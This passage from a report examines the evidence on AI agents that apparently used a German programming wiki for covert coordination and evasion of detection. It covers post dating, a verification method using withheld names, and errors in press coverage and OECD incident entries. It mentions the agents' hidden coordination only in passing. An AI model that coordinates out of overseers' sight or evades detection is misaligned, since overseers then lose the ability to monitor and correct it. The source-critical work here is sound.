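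Researchers can set aside most imitations by counting only posts that a server dated before September 4. Cable and colleagues' scans run into September, so the latest ones need more caution than those from March. For posts with no reliable date, it would have helped if the original researchers had held back some details, as police do to test confessions. They could have kept 200 of the 3,700 names secret. A newly reported site that contained several of those 200 names would then be much more convincing than one that contained only published names. However, outsiders couldn't have checked the full data until the researchers released the rest.

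Publication also led to reporting errors that a later researcher could mistake for evidence. Ars Technica reported that the agents were probably in a test of their hacking abilities, but the posts are about web lookups, so the article may have confused this case with the Hugging Face case. Nolan wrote that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, but the first and last posts were 40 days apart, and the agents were active on only 28 of those days.

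The largest errors are in the OECD's database of AI incidents. An AI-generated summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (OECD, 2026) gives the starting date as May 2023. A second entry on the same events, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026), places them in spring 2024. Anyone counting incidents by year from these summaries would count the same events twice, once in 2023 and once in 2024, instead of once in 2026.
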